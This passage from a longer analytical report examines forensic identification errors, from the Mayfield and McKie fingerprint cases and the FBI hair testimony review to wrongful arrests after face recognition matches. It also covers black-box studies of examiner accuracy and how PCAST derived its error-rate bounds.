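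The evidence of contextual bias is stronger for the response to the Spanish objection. The examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they identified him, but they had learned of it, and of his client, by the time the Spanish report arrived. One admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements. The investigators thought this knowledge probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, though they put more weight on the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence in its examiners.

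Verification's role in the error is less clear. Some members of the international panel said Massey's knowledge of the first result had tainted his check. Massey declined to be interviewed and had not been required to write down his reasoning. The investigators found no compelling evidence that the procedure caused the error, partly because Moses, who was under no pressure to support an FBI colleague, made the same mistake.

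Moses was independent of the FBI, but Mayfield's arrest and the fingerprint match had already been in the newspapers, so he probably knew what the FBI had concluded. His mistake is therefore weak evidence of how a verifier without that knowledge would have done. The investigators still recommended that the FBI adopt some form of blind verification, and that examiners record what they see in a mark before they look at a suspect's print.

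The FBI at first publicly attributed the error to the poor quality of the Spanish image, an explanation the Office of the Inspector General rejected. In its response to the Inspector General's report, quoted in ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*, the FBI thanked the investigators and stressed that they had found no misconduct. That was true, but it makes the case more worrying, because experienced people made the error while following procedures that permitted it.

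### The McKie case

A Scottish case shows how long such a dispute can last when nobody finds the true source of the print. In 1997, police in Kilmarnock were investigating the murder of Marion Ross in her home. Examiners at the Scottish Criminal Record Office attributed a mark on the bathroom door frame to Shirley McKie, a police officer working on the case. McKie said she had never gone past the porch.

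She repeated this under oath at David Asbury's trial for the murder, and prosecutors charged her with perjury. A jury acquitted her in 1999 after two American experts testified that the mark was not hers. The same office had also attributed to Ross a print on a tin that was part of the evidence against Asbury. An appeal court quashed Asbury's conviction in 2002.

Police inspectors concluded in 2000 that the mark on the door frame was not McKie's, but examiners from the office continued to defend the identification. The Scottish government paid her £750,000 in 2006 without admitting liability, and ministers announced a public inquiry in 2008. Its chairman, the Northern Irish judge Sir Anthony Campbell, reported in December 2011.

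The Fingerprint Inquiry found that the examiners had misidentified both the mark on the door frame and the print on the tin. It attributed the mistakes to human error and found no conspiracy or impropriety, because the examiners had genuinely held their opinions. It also found that fingerprint examiners were poorly equipped to give reasons for their conclusions, which they were used to treating as certain and which others seldom challenged.

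The inquiry made 86 recommendations, including that courts should treat fingerprint evidence as opinion rather than fact, and that examiners should stop claiming 100% certainty or otherwise suggesting that their method cannot fail. It was concerned about the method's limits, especially for complex marks, and about examiners who could not explain how they had reached a conclusion. It did not find fingerprint comparison inherently unreliable.

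When an examiner calls a conclusion an opinion, the court learns that the examiner may be wrong, but not how often. "In my opinion, this is her fingerprint" is still a categorical conclusion. The change in wording at least gives a lawyer a reason to ask how the examiner reached that conclusion.

The FBI took 66 days to withdraw its identification of Mayfield and another 53 to name Daoud. In Scotland, more than 14 years passed between the identification of McKie and the inquiry's finding. The Mayfield error was corrected sooner partly because the Spanish police had an independent laboratory, access to the original evidence and, eventually, a man whose finger fitted the whole mark. The FBI stood by its identification when they objected on April 13, but withdrew it within five days of their match to another man. McKie had only her own word and the opinions of other experts, so the dispute still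 depended on examiners' conflicting judgements.

In both cases, disagreement among experts was not enough to make the institution admit its error. An innocent person usually cannot produce the real culprit's fingerprint, so a laboratory that waits for such proof before reconsidering will leave most of its errors uncorrected.

### The FBI's hair testimony

In the Mayfield and McKie cases, the comparisons were wrong. An expert can also compare two samples correctly and then overstate the result in court. Hair examiners made this second kind of error on a large scale.

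Before DNA testing was common, examiners compared hairs under a microscope by colour, thickness, pigment and other features. If a hair from the crime scene looked like the suspect's, the suspect could have been its source. Nobody had data on how many other people had similar hair, so examiners had no basis for calling a match rare.

In 2012 the FBI and the Justice Department began reviewing FBI testimony about hair comparisons, after DNA tests had cleared men in Washington, D.C., who were convicted partly on such evidence. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers took part. The review covered cases from before 2000 in which the FBI had linked a hair to a particular person. Officials identified nearly 3,000 cases that might qualify, then looked for the trial transcripts.

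They announced the first results in April 2015. Examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 (96%) of the 268 trials in which their testimony counted against the defendant. Some had said or implied that the hair could have come only from the defendant. Others had given a probability without data, or cited the number of hairs they had examined in their careers as if it showed how rare a match was. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases.

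The department promised to notify the defendants and prosecutors in the affected cases. The FBI offered new DNA tests if a court or prosecutor requested them, and in federal cases the department agreed not to argue that a challenge had come too late.

The 96% is a rate of overstated testimony, not of hairs matched to the wrong person. The reviewers read transcripts and did not compare the hairs again. Some of the defendants were guilty, and some of the hairs were theirs. But nearly every examiner whose testimony was reviewed had overstated the evidence, so the cause was the laboratory's training and habits rather than a few bad witnesses.

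### A software fault in DNA analysis

Software that calculates likelihood ratios can also be wrong. STRmix calculates them for DNA mixtures, which are samples containing material from several people. In March 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding fault in STRmix had affected the likelihood ratios in 60 criminal cases.

The developers corrected the program, and the laboratory recalculated the affected results. The developers have also published a list of known faults and the conditions under which each occurs. Such a fault does not necessarily mean the software's result implicated the wrong person. If it changes a ratio from 10 billion to 2 billion, the conclusion stays the same, but a smaller change could matter a great deal when the ratio is near 1.

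A coding fault repeats in every case that meets the same conditions, so it can affect many more people than one examiner's mistake. But it is also easier to trace, because a laboratory that keeps the input data and a record of the software version can find the affected cases and run them again. Nobody can rerun Green's examination of the Madrid print, and without the seven minutiae he had marked, the investigators would have had little evidence of how his reading had changed.

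### What exonerations add

Single cases cannot show whether their errors are typical, so researchers have studied groups of people who were convicted and later cleared. In *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, Garrett and Neufeld (2009) identified 156 Americans who were exonerated by DNA tests after trials that included testimony by forensic analysts for the prosecution. They obtained transcripts for 137 of these cases, 128 of which involved a sexual assault.

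Testimony counted as invalid if its conclusion misstated the data or had no data to support it. By that standard, prosecution analysts gave invalid testimony in 82 of the trials, or 60%. Those 82 trials involved 72 analysts from 52 laboratories, medical practices or hospitals in 25 states.

Gary Dotson's 1979 rape trial shows how an accurate test can lead to invalid testimony. An analyst told the jury that the semen came from someone with type B blood, like Dotson and 11% of white people. The analyst did not say that the victim also had type B blood. Her fluids were in the sample and could have hidden the man's blood type, so any man could have been the source. The laboratory had measured the blood type correctly, but the right figure was 100%, not 11%. The researchers found 48 cases with the same general error of presenting evidence that proved nothing as if it incriminated the defendant.

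In 23 cases, analysts explained away evidence that favoured the defendant. At Paul Kordonowy's trial, a test found blood group substances that neither he nor the victim had, which should have excluded him. The analyst suggested, without support, that bacteria might have produced them. In 13 cases, analysts gave incorrect statistics. One halved the frequency of a blood type from 35% to 17.5% because only men could have left semen, although 35% of men have that type too.

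Defence lawyers rarely challenged such testimony, and courts often refused to pay for defence experts. The defence did call an expert in 19 trials, and Garrett and Neufeld judged that all of these experts testified properly. The experts often pointed out flaws in the prosecution's evidence.

Garrett and Neufeld found invalid testimony in 25 of 65 trials with hair evidence (38%), far below the 96% in the FBI review. The two figures measure different things. The FBI counted only testimony that helped the prosecution, and it treated improper appeals to an examiner's experience as invalid. Garrett and Neufeld included trials in which the analyst said the hair proved nothing or pointed away from the defendant, and many of the analysts in their study worked for state or local laboratories.

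The study has weaknesses that its authors acknowledge. Both authors had represented some of the exonerated people, and Neufeld co-founded the Innocence Project. Law students reviewed the transcripts as a check, but they could see how the authors had classified them. Critics found the same weakness in the FBI's verification of the Mayfield print. The transcripts are public, however, so anyone who doubts a classification can read the testimony.

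A larger study by John Morgan, an independent consultant, separates wrong comparisons from other errors. The National Institute of Justice's *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023) reports his results. He analysed 732 cases from the National Registry of Exonerations, a database of people cleared after conviction. The cases included 1,391 forensic examinations in 34 disciplines. He found errors related to forensic evidence in 635 cases and 891 examinations.

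Morgan sorted the errors into five types:

1. misstatements in a forensic report
2. wrong identifications or classifications, whether honest or fraudulent
3. errors in testimony at trial
4. errors by lawyers or judges, such as excluding valid evidence
5. failures to collect, examine or report evidence

One examination could contain several types. The next table shows the results for six disciplines.

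| Discipline | Examinations | With any error | With a wrong identification or classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bite marks | 44 | 77% | 73% |
| Serology (mostly blood typing) | 204 | 68% | 26% |
| Firearms | 66 | 39% | 26% |
| Hair comparison | 143 | 59% | 20% |
| Fingerprints | 87 | 46% | 18% |
| DNA | 64 | 64% | 14% |

Nearly all the bite mark examinations with errors included a wrong identification or classification, compared with only about a third of the hair examinations with errors. Rules on what an expert may say would help with overstated hair evidence, but they would not make a bite mark comparison accurate. Morgan also found that most of the faulty hair testimony had met the standards of its time, so an examiner who followed the rules could still mislead a jury.

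Almost all the fingerprint errors in his data involved fraud or uncertified examiners who had clearly violated basic standards. Mayfield's case fits neither description, and it could not have appeared in the data because he was never convicted. Exoneration studies miss errors that are caught before trial or never caught, so they are a poor guide to how competent examiners make mistakes on difficult prints.

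The percentages in the table also don't measure how often forensic examiners make mistakes. Morgan started with exonerations that the registry had already linked to false or misleading forensic evidence, so a high share of errors was inevitable. Calculating an error rate requires a count of all comparisons, including the correct ones, and a reliable way to know the right answer, which black-box studies are designed to provide.

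It is equally hard to say how many of these convictions the forensic evidence caused. *Wrongful Convictions and DNA Exonerations* (2017), an article in the National Institute of Justice's journal, examined 133 DNA exonerations in which the registry listed forensic evidence as a factor. It was the sole factor in only three. The others also involved problems such as mistaken witnesses, false confessions or official misconduct, so a jury might have convicted without the forensic testimony. The number of cases is also disputed, with the Innocence Project listing 157 and the registry 133.

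According to the same article, Jon Gould, a researcher on wrongful convictions, and his colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing innocent people who were convicted with innocent defendants who were acquitted or had their charges dismissed. If a problem is equally common in both groups, it cannot explain why one group was convicted. Ten factors distinguished the convictions, including misinterpretation of forensic evidence at trial, a weak defence and evidence that the prosecution had withheld. This is stronger evidence than a list of exonerations, although the two groups may still have differed in ways that the researchers did not measure.

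The article suggests that the spread of laboratory accreditation may help explain why it found few wrongful convictions linked to forensic science after the mid-1990s. But DNA testing replaced blood typing in the same period, and recent errors have had less time to come to light, so without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much accreditation contributed. It may well have helped, but it does not rule out a wrong match, since the FBI laboratory that misidentified Mayfield was accredited.

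## Case reports: wrongful arrests after face recognition searches

The examiners who misidentified Mayfield were specialists, but when American police run a face recognition search, the investigating officer often decides whether a candidate is the culprit, sometimes with a witness's help. Most information about the resulting wrongful arrests comes from lawsuits and news reports.

### The Dillon case

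Robert Dillon, the man with the "93% match", caught crabs for a living in Fort Myers, Florida. This account of his case comes from the *First Amended Complaint*, which his lawyers filed in July 2026 against the city of Jacksonville Beach, the Jacksonville sheriff and two officers. A complaint contains one side's allegations, but parts of this one quote police notes and the warrant application, so they are fairly easy to check. Other parts are alleged "upon information and belief", which means the lawyers think they are true but lack direct proof.

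Late on November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. The next morning, an officer played the security footage on a computer and took two photos of the screen with his phone. According to the complaint, the photos show a blurry face, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

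The restaurant's manager told the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a regular customer. She had been busy that night and had not heard everything he said to the girl.

O'Connell sent pictures of the man to neighbouring agencies. On December 15, Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that he had put the pictures through a face recognition program. O'Connell recorded the result in notes as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The complaint alleges that Walters used the phone photographs for the search without checking their quality, and that he did not tell O'Connell how many other candidates the search returned or how they scored.

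The complaint does not name the program Walters used. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the sheriff's office uses FACES, a Florida police system with algorithms from the vendor Idemia, but the office may have access to other programs. Nobody can tell how strong a 93% score is as evidence without knowing which program produced it.

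O'Connell phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon said that he lived in Fort Myers, had never been to Jacksonville Beach except to drive past the exit, and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. By Dillon's account, O'Connell answered, "I'm convinced it's you." Dillon then phoned the Jacksonville Beach police, and someone there told him O'Connell's call sounded like a scam.

On January 10, 2024, another officer showed the manager six photographs, including one of Dillon. She picked him and wrote that she was 100% sure. According to the complaint, nobody showed the photographs to the girl. Two days later, an analyst searched the county's licence plate readers for Dillon's two vehicles and found no sighting of either on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

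The case file has no entries from then until late July except one from January 19. On July 31, O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The application cited the 93% match and the manager's choice. The complaint says that it left out:

- the negative result from the licence plate readers
- the manager's statement that the man was a regular customer, and the fact that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away
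- Dillon's denial and his description of the scar
- the poor quality of the images
- the department's own rule that search results are only leads

The plate reader result is weak evidence on its own, since a driver may not pass a reader or may use someone else's car. The manager's statement is much stronger, because a man who lives 300 miles away is unlikely to be a regular at a fast food restaurant. It also came from the witness whose line-up choice the police relied on.

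A deputy arrested Dillon at his home on August 26, in front of his wife. He spent the night in custody, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on October 24, but it took nearly a year to clear his record. The complaint says that no agency has apologised, and that Jacksonville Beach promoted O'Connell to corporal that December.

Police dispute that the search was the only reason for the arrest. According to Biometric Update, they say two witnesses picked Dillon's photograph, but the complaint describes only one, the manager. Even if there was a second witness, a line-up is a poor way to check a face search.

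### How a line-up repeats the machine's error

In an ordinary photo line-up, police already suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his face, such as a car seen near the crime. If he is innocent, he probably doesn't look much like the culprit. A face search changes this, and the error then repeats itself as follows:

1. The culprit is missing from the gallery or ranks low, so the software returns other people who look like him.
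2. Police choose one of these candidates. He is innocent, but the software selected him from perhaps millions of people because he resembles the culprit.
3. An officer adds "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent. The officer chooses them because they look like the candidate, and nobody compares them with the culprit.
4. The fillers are therefore copies of a copy. They resemble the culprit only as far as they resemble the candidate, so he is usually the closest likeness in the set.
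5. The witness remembers the culprit's face and picks the photograph nearest to it.

Even if the witness has a good memory and the officer follows every rule, the witness is most likely to pick the innocent man whom the software matched. If the software found the culprit, the witness will probably pick him too, so the choice does little to distinguish a right match from a wrong one.

A witness's pick from a line-up can be much weaker evidence when a face search produced the suspect, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose 60% of witnesses pick the culprit when his photograph is in the set. When it isn't, 30% pick somebody, and an innocent suspect with no special likeness to the culprit gets a sixth of those picks, or 5% of witnesses. The likelihood ratio of a pick is then 60 divided by 5, or 12. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike found by a face search, perhaps 40% of witnesses pick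 him, and the ratio falls to 1.5. If the odds were even before the line-up, a pick raises the probability that police have the right man to 92% in the first case but only to 60% in the second.

A second witness who views the same set has the same problem, because the lookalike is the closest likeness for both of them. An officer who compares the candidate's photograph with the probe image can catch a candidate who plainly looks different, but will miss a close lookalike. Evidence unrelated to appearance, such as phone location, bank records or a work rota, does not have this weakness.

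The complaint says that in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests it counts, police used a photo line-up and the witness chose the wrong person. It describes the innocent candidate as "almost invariably" the closest match to the culprit, which is probably too strong, since a filler can also happen to look like the culprit. But the basic argument is sound even when the software is good, because a better algorithm searching a gallery without the culprit will find a better lookalike.

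### Other arrests

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false face recognition match and a photo line-up, and held him for about thirty hours. The city later settled with him for $300,000. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 after an officer confirmed a face recognition match by eye. Parks had been miles from the crime scene and had an alibi that police could have checked.

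After a false face recognition match, Randal Reid was arrested in Georgia in November 2022 on a warrant from Louisiana, where he had never been. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that a Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay him $200,000. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after another false match.

In September 2023, the Peppermill Casino in Reno called the police on Jason Killinger after its surveillance system misidentified him as a trespasser. The Civil Rights Lawyer's blog post *Wrong Woman Jailed 13 Days For Triple Fatal Crash*, which also covers Killinger's arrest, says that he showed officers his Real ID, a driver's licence that meets federal security standards, but they believed the software.

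Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, lost the most time to a wrongful arrest. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes her lawsuit, which says that a woman used a fake ID at several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo searched with the photograph on the ID, and the software returned Lipps's social media picture as a potential lead. A Fargo detective then requested a warrant, although the woman in the banks' camera footage differed from Lipps in build, facial features and tattoos.

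The probe image in her case was the photograph on a fake ID, which might not have shown the person carrying it. Even a correct match would have identified only the person in the photograph, and police would still have had to show that this person was the woman in the bank.

US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She spent months in a Tennessee jail, partly because of alleged probation violations there, before officers took her to North Dakota. She was released on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home and her car.

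In September 2026, Lipps sued the city of Fargo and the detective for $10 million. Police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face recognition software.

The next table compares five of the arrests, including a second one that followed a search by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office.

| Person arrested | Evidence of innocence | Time in custody | Outcome |
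|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | An alibi miles away | 10 days | Lawsuit |
| Randal Reid | Had never been to Louisiana | Nearly a week | $200,000 settlement |
| Robert Dillon | Lived 300 miles from a restaurant where the culprit was a regular | Overnight | Charges dropped, lawsuit |
| Angela Lipps | Bank records from Tennessee | July to Christmas Eve | Charges dropped, lawsuit |
| Jalil Richardson | Timesheets from a job in North Carolina | Nearly three months | Charges dropped |

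Reid, Lipps and Richardson were each accused of a crime in a state where they did not live. That should have made police doubt the matches, but it made things worse for Lipps and Richardson, because each was held in one jail before being moved to another.

The cases have no single technical fault in common. Dillon's probe was a poor picture, but Lipps's was an ID photograph. Officers described Dillon's result as a "93% match" and Lipps's as a potential lead. The complaint also describes the 2015 arrest of Willie Allen Lynch in Jacksonville over a $50 drug sale. The software gave a low score, but an analyst told detectives that Lynch was the likely culprit and later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked. A misleading percentage may have made Dillon's case worse, but people were also jailed in cases without one.

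### Jacksonville in 2026

Richardson was arrested after a man sold a stolen car in a Jacksonville supermarket car park in April 2025. Atlanta Black Star reports that the buyer paid $30,000 and later found that he could not register the car. The sheriff's office ran a face recognition search on an image of the seller, which returned Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, as a candidate. The complaint says that officers called this an "85% match". The buyer then picked Richardson from a photo line-up, which the complaint says was the only further step officers took.

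SA Observer's *Florida Police Used AI to Jail A Black Man* reports that he later said the other men in the line-up looked nothing like him. If so, he stood out from them, which added to the bias already present because the face search had selected him for his resemblance to the person in the image.

Police arrested Richardson in March 2026. He told Action News Jax that investigators had never checked whether he was in Florida (*Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, 2026). Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after his lawyer produced timesheets showing he was at work 400 miles away. He lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

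The sheriff's office said that it was wrong to assume face recognition had been the deciding factor. But Richardson's wife told reporters that an officer gave the 85% score as the reason for the charge, according to AfroTech. The line-up was formally additional evidence, but the search had determined whose photograph went into it.

*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another Jacksonville case, which came to light in September. Police wrongly arrested a 38-year-old man, whom Payne calls Nick, in a child sex sting. The case cost him $45,000. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge it, but a police report that should have been removed remained.

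The officer who arrested Nick is not on the prosecutors' "Brady list" of police whose credibility is in doubt. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) cites a spokesman who said that officers generally go on the list for dishonesty or an arrest, not for mistakes. The rule is reasonable for a list about honesty, but it means defence lawyers will not learn from the list that an officer trusted a false match.

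### Why the count is not an error rate

According to the July 2026 complaint, there have been 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches. The complaint names 15 people, including Dillon, but one of them is Lynch, who maintained that the match was false and could not get the records he wanted in order to challenge it.

At least two more people belong on the list, Nick and Alain Vizcay Osorio. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. These two bring the total to 17, or 18 with Killinger, whose case began with a search by a casino rather than by police.

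The true number is probably higher, because these arrests take a long time to become public. The complaint gives both the date of the arrest and the date it became public for 13 of them, and the median delay is about eight months. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public, and Kimberlee Williams's arrest, made at the request of Maryland police, took nearly five. Some wrongful arrests from 2025 and 2026 are therefore probably still unknown. Others may never become public, for instance if an innocent person pleads guilty or never learns that police used a face recognition search.

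There is also no total count of searches to use as a denominator. At least 196 agencies had access to Florida's FACES system in 2022. The complaint alleges that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had no written policy requiring audits of its searches and their outcomes. Without records of both, no one can calculate an error rate for an agency or for the country.

Even with a total, the error rate would depend on the denominator. Suppose that American police had run a million searches and made 17 wrongful arrests. That is one wrongful arrest in about 59,000 searches. But if only 1,000 of those searches had led to an arrest based on a match and a line-up, 1.7% of those arrests would have been wrongful. The million searches and the 1,000 arrests are invented figures, and both rates leave out undiscovered errors.

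The known cases are also concentrated in a few places. Four of the 17 come from the Jacksonville area and three from Detroit. Police there may make more mistakes, or local lawyers and reporters may be better at finding them, but a list of cases cannot show which.

### The police reply

Police and vendors can reasonably argue that a face search can give detectives a name when they have no other leads, and that a list of wrongful arrests leaves out the crimes that searches helped to solve. They can also point out that the software returned similar faces, as it is designed to do. On this view, the mistake was to arrest someone without checking, which police did long before they had face recognition.

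The written rules support this view. Jacksonville Beach's policy calls search results "strictly investigative leads". According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police had a similar rule. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, told ABC News that its training is "unequivocally clear" on this point and that results are never "matches" (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026). It blamed Dillon's arrest entirely on the officer. Dillon's first lawsuit named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, but the amended complaint does not.

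Figures for the benefits are harder to find. CaraComp's website quotes an unnamed customer who says the product identified faces "with 99.5% accuracy". That figure doesn't measure how many crimes the searches solved or how many innocent people they brought under suspicion.

The argument that the investigation was at fault is strong. In nearly every case described here, checking an alibi, a bank record or the person's ID would have exposed the error. O'Connell had asked for the plate reader data himself. If the complaint is right, he then left it out of the warrant application, which was not a software error.

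But the argument does not excuse the technology or the agencies that run it. Before the search, nothing connected Dillon to Jacksonville Beach. A tip or a fingerprint can also point to an innocent person, but a face search picks out the few people, among millions, whom a witness is most likely to mistake for the culprit. The usual next step for police is a line-up, which cannot reliably detect the mistake.

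The written policies were also too vague to help. Jacksonville Beach told its officers to make their own "identity determination" but, according to the complaint, did not say what evidence would be enough. An officer who got a match and then ran a line-up could reasonably think he had followed the rule. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, similarly criticizes Jacksonville police for treating candidates as grounds for arrest rather than as leads.

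Several agencies were involved, and each could also blame another. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office blamed the Jacksonville Beach officer. Jacksonville Beach said the State Attorney's Office was responsible for the decision on a warrant. The deputy who came to Dillon's door told him, "it's all Jacksonville." The Jacksonville sheriff said he would probably kick out anyone who brought him a face recognition hit as grounds for an arrest. But the complaint alleges that his office did not change how it passed on results after Dillon's case collapsed. Seventeen months later, the office had Richardson arrested on an "85% match" and a line-up.

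## Accuracy tests and the dispute over what they permit

Black-box studies record the total number of comparisons needed to calculate an error rate, a figure missing from lists of wrongful arrests and exonerations. Researchers give examiners samples whose true source only the researchers know, and count the wrong answers without asking how the examiners reached them.

### The 2011 fingerprint study

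After the Mayfield error, an FBI review committee called for a test of how well fingerprint examiners perform. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues reported the results in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). They built 744 pairs, each with a latent mark and a print from a known person. In 520 pairs, the same finger had made both. For the other 224, they searched the FBI's database of 58 million people for prints that resembled the mark but came from someone else.

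The 169 examiners had a median of ten years' experience. Each received about 100 pairs of prints and had several weeks to finish. Software showed the mark first, and the examiner decided whether it had enough detail to use. If it did, the second print appeared and the examiner chose identification, exclusion or inconclusive. A false positive is an identification when the prints came from different fingers, and a false negative is an exclusion when they came from the same finger.

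Examiners made six false positives in 4,083 comparisons of different fingers, a rate of 0.1%. False negatives were far more common, at 7.5%. Most examiners (85%) made at least one, although 65% said they were unaware of ever wrongly excluding anyone since their training. Examiners work in a culture that treats a false positive as the worse mistake, which may partly explain why false negatives were more common.

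The examiners who made the six false positive identifications rated only two of those comparisons as difficult, so their sense of difficulty gave little warning of the errors.

No two examiners made the same false positive, though an average of 23 examiners saw each pair. Ulery and colleagues conclude that blind verification should be highly effective against such errors. The result is good evidence for the pairs they tested, but those 224 different-finger pairs may not include one as deceptive as Mayfield's print and Daoud's.

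Examiners in the study also gave a weaker answer, "inconclusive with corresponding features", in 6.2% of comparisons. The prints came from the same finger in 80.6% of those, compared with 99.8% of identifications. Since the prints came from the same finger in 59% of all comparisons, the weaker answer has a likelihood ratio of only about 3. A detective might still find it useful as a lead, if the report made clear how weak it was.

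### A repeat with a larger database

By 2021 the FBI's database held prints from about 128 million people, and its search software had improved. *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*, the draft instructions for a new test, describes the concern that examiners might make more mistakes as a result, because a better search of a larger database should return wrong candidates that look more like the mark.

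*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) tested 156 examiners on prints from the new system. In four fifths of each examiner's pairs, the two prints came from different fingers, compared with about a third in the earlier study. The next table gives each result as a share of all answers, including those where the examiner judged a print unusable.

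| Answer | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

On the same basis, the 2011 study had 0.1% false positives and 5.3% false negatives. The apparent doubling of false positives since then is weak evidence that accuracy declined, because one participant made most of the later ones. Without that person, the rate would be about 0.1% or lower. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database had raised the rate, and suggested that the precautions some agencies take with search results may be working. Again, no two examiners made the same false positive, but a second examiner repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions.

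The share of identifications that were wrong differs from the false positive rate. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, report 2,830 answers on same-finger pairs and 11,394 on different-finger pairs. That works out at about 1,770 correct identifications and about 23 false ones, so a little over 1% of identifications were wrong, compared with 0.2% in 2011. Most of the increase comes from a higher proportion of different-finger pairs, which gave examiners more chances to accept a wrong candidate. Examiners at a laboratory that works mainly from database searches also see many wrong candidates, so the same effect applies to them.

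### Two reports and the replies

The 2011 study appeared two years after the National Academy of Sciences sharply criticized the field in its report *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009). Khan and Carriquiry (2023) recount in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* that the academy treated DNA from a single person as the gold standard. It was especially critical of disciplines in which an examiner compares patterns by eye, such as fingerprints, shoe prints and firearms. The academy asked for research on accuracy and bias, mandatory accreditation of laboratories and certification of examiners. It also asked for laboratories to be independent of the police and for a new federal institute to oversee the field, but Congress never created the institute.

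In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists, set a more specific test in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. Under this test, a method that depends on an examiner's judgement is "foundationally valid" only if black-box studies have measured its error rate. The studies should use many examiners and realistic samples, and their analysis should be fixed in advance. They should also come from more than one group and be run or overseen by people with no stake in the result.

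Fingerprint comparison passed, but PCAST warned that its false positive rate was substantial and probably higher than many jurors would expect. Firearms comparison had only one suitable study and did not pass. Bite mark comparison was "far from meeting the scientific standards", according to the Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics*.

The National District Attorneys Association accused PCAST of usurping the role of the courts. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners answered that decades of studies had already shown that its methods were valid. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt PCAST's recommendations on which evidence courts should admit, according to The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016).

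PCAST then asked its critics to name any well-designed studies it had missed. It received 26 written responses, and the Justice Department concluded that the department had none to add. Many older firearms studies existed, but in a common design every test bullet had a match among the samples provided. Examiners could then solve the harder comparisons by elimination, which they cannot do in a real case, where the gun that fired the bullet may not be among those compared.

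In 2021 the U.S. Department of Justice published a fuller reply. The department denied that pattern comparison is measurement science and said there is more than one scientific way to validate a method. It also argued that no single error rate applies to all laboratories, examiners or cases. The Innocence Project (2021) responded that the argument about measurement missed PCAST's point.

The department is right that there is no universal error rate, and Ulery and colleagues had themselves warned that averages across such varied examiners and prints have limited value. But the argument also weakens the position of prosecutors who cite a low rate to reassure a judge. According to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022), American judges usually find the error rates low enough to favour admitting the evidence, and are told that the results apply to examiners in general. The older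 reports still matter in court. New Jersey's Supreme Court relied on both in 2026 when it ordered a hearing on fingerprint evidence, as Ankney reports in *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*.

### Where "1 in 306" and "1 in 18" come from

PCAST thought jurors should hear that false fingerprint matches could be as common as 1 in 306 according to the FBI study, or 1 in 18 according to a study by another laboratory. Both figures are upper bounds, higher than the error rates the studies observed.

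For the FBI study, PCAST left out inconclusive answers. That left six errors in 3,628 conclusive answers on different-finger pairs, or about 1 in 600. Another six errors could easily have been three or ten, so PCAST looked for the highest error rate that was still reasonably compatible with the result. It used the rate p at which examiners would make six errors or fewer only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{3628}{k}p^k(1-p)^{3628-k}=0.05$$

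The solution is about 0.33%, or 1 in 306. At that rate, one would expect about 12 errors in the study, and six or fewer would be fairly unlikely.

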